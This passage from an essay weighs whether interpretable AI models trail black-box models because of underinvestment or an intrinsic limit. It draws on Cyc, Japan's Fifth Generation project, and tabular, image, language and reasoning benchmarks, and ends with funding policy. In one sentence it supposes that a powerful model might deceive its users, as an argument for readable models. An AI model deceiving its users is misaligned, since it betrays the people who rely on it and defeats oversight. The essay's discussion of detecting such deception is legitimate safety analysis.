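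MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was at last ready for commercial use. Liu says the secrecy of Lenat's company made Cyc's failure worse. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, defends Cyc's goal but not the product. He doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but thinks somebody still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense.

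Cyc cost $200 million over 40 years, or $5 million a year, so a defender could also say that it was underfunded. But because people wrote its rules by hand, ten times the money would have bought perhaps ten times as many rules. A neural network can learn from more text without anyone writing down what the text means.

The Fifth Generation project was larger. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) on it between 1982 and 1992, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The project gave symbolic AI its own specialised hardware. About 100 young engineers built parallel computers for logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out what follows.

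Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credits the engineers with showing that logic could be a single framework for designing both machines and software. But he estimated that the economic impact was "probably close to zero", though he thought it might be enormous in the long run. According to *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, other researchers couldn't build on the results because most of the software ran only on the project's own hardware.

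The favourable evaluations should be read with some caution. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, describes the evaluation workshop as a campaign in which logic-programming researchers took turns praising the project and urging officials to extend it. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, respond to critics by arguing that the project was basic research and that the government never meant it to make Japanese industry more competitive.

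Cyc and the Fifth Generation project are evidence that money, and even custom hardware, couldn't turn hand-written logic into general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence about EBMs or Steerling, which learn from data. People also wrongly thought that the failure of early neural networks showed a permanent limit.

### What would tell the two explanations apart?

The most direct test is to train a readable model and a black box with the same compute, data and amount of tuning. If the readable model does just as well, its poor results elsewhere come from having less of these. If it does worse, the cause may be an intrinsic limit, or a design that people have had less time to improve. Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network using newer techniques but no extra data, and it made about 60% fewer errors than the original. A five-year-old readable design may have room for similar improvements.

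How the gap changes as models grow is therefore also important. Suppose a readable model needs 8 times as much compute as a black box for the same results, and that developers use four times as much compute each year. If the multiple stays at 8, the readable model is always a year and a half behind. But if it doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 64 after a thousandfold increase. The readable model is then three years behind, and the lag is still growing.

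Finally, researchers can check whether extra work has narrowed the gap before. If it has, more investment will probably help, at least for a while. If years of work have made no difference, the limit is more likely to be intrinsic.

### Tables and images

Extra work on interpretable models has helped a lot on tabular data. On TabArena, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) closed about four-fifths of the gap between linear models and LightGBM's boosted trees, but foundation models then opened a new gap.

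The scarce resource for closing the new gap is people working on the problem, not money for compute. Training TabAbax took about 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $9,000 at $3 an hour, and many university groups could afford that for a readable model to compete with it. The few attempts so far are encouraging. TICL³ came within 1.1 percentage points of the foundation model it uses, although a regulator can't check TICL³ as easily as an EBM.

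Part of an EBM's gap must be intrinsic, because a sum of curves and pairwise terms cannot express a pattern that depends on three features together, however much compute is used. On noisy tabular data, such as loan and arrest records, there is little or no gap.

TabArena uses fixed datasets, so it can't measure gains like those on New York's electrical grid, where readable models helped Rudin's team correct the data. Rudin told Scallan that the black-box model she had tried first suggested repairs that made no sense.

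On images, ProtoQuant is close to a test at equal compute, because it keeps a trained network and replaces only the last step. It lost between 0.6 and 3.0 points on ImageNet across three networks, and 1.2 with the most accurate one. The networks differ in design as well as size, so these results don't show how the gap changes with scale.

The loss in accuracy is much larger if people also want to understand how the network reaches the last step. In Saralajew and colleagues' study, the strictest concept model classified only about 25% of the birds correctly, compared with about 73% for an ordinary concept bottleneck. More funding could recover some of the difference by paying for more careful labels.

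Money is less likely to fix networks with provable robustness, because their certified accuracy rises so slowly with more data and compute.

### Language

For language, the results depend on the design. Weight-sparse networks and ParityTransformers both need many times more compute than dense ones, while Steerling's developers found no sign that the overhead of its concept layer grows with scale. Madsen and colleagues add that the layer would make up less than 1% of the parameters in a model the size of today's largest, but a small share of parameters is little evidence of how much accuracy the model loses.

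Developers have never trained a readable language model at close to the scale of the leading ones. Training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations. Training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 6,000 times as many. At the same chip prices, training Steerling would cost about $160,000 and training Grok-3 about $970 million.

Steerling's scaling results can't predict how a readable model would do with Grok-3's compute. The simpler of the two formulas that Madsen and colleagues fitted predicts that this much compute would lower Steerling's loss from 2.72 to about 1.45. Their other formula puts the lowest possible loss at 1.94, even with unlimited compute. Both formulas fit the small models, but their predictions differ greatly at a scale 6,000 times as large.

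The 6,000-fold difference doesn't prove underinvestment either, because we would expect a large difference even if readable language models were intrinsically worse. Investors would spend little on them in that case, but they would also spend little on models that were just as good and started late, because in Arthur's model each person picks whatever works better today.

Investors may well have judged the profits from readable models correctly. They can see that two of the three readable designs need many times more compute, and a company with an equally good model that hospitals and banks could inspect would have a strong selling point. But if readable models would mainly benefit the public, for example by making it easier to notice that a powerful model is deceiving its users, investors seeking their own returns could still spend less on them than society would want.

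### Reasoning

Investment by Google DeepMind, ByteDance and others has already closed a gap in mathematics. AlphaProof needed several days for the problems it solved at the 2024 Olympiad, while formal provers solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam. This progress shows that systems that write checkable proofs can keep up with those that write unchecked ones, although the networks that find the proofs are still opaque.

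Readable programs and notes have had mixed results. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on the same puzzles, which is close to a test at equal compute. The copy that wrote programs solved slightly more of the test tasks than the copy that predicted answers directly. But GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its readable notes than when it also kept its hidden reasoning and had software to condense long histories. This suggests that some useful reasoning is hard to put into notes, or that nobody has trained models to take good enough notes.

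Searching for programs without a neural network almost certainly has an intrinsic limit, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

### What each answer means for steering AI

If the gap comes from underinvestment, governments and foundations could change the course of AI by funding readable models early. The best argument for this is that such models may have only a fixed handicap, which would matter less as compute gets cheaper, while opaque models get harder to replace as more people build on them. Supporters could ask public bodies to buy readable systems, pay lump sums for readable models that companies can't profit from, and train more people to build such models. Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes where an equally good readable model exists would also become more useful as readable models improved.

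Lock-in may be weaker in AI than in Arthur's examples. Typists would have had to learn a new keyboard, but AI companies already retrain their models often. A company could add a concept layer to its next model without buying new chips. Weight-sparse networks would need new chips and software, so early support would matter more for them.

If the limit is intrinsic, funding general readable models would produce systems that few people choose to use. A government that required them everywhere would give up useful abilities that developers in other countries would keep. On this view, it is better to use readable models where they already match black boxes, put opaque models behind proof checkers and other verified software, and improve post-hoc explanations for the rest. The best argument for this approach is that it works with the models people use and doesn't depend on a breakthrough.

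Arthur warns that exploring many unknown technologies is expensive and that a technology's eventual benefits can be hard to judge. A sensible funder would therefore start with an experiment that could prove either side wrong. For language, this could mean training two models at the EU's compute threshold, one with a concept layer and one without, for about $42 million in total. If the model with the layer did much worse than expected from small-scale results, funders could stop before spending a billion dollars on a larger one.
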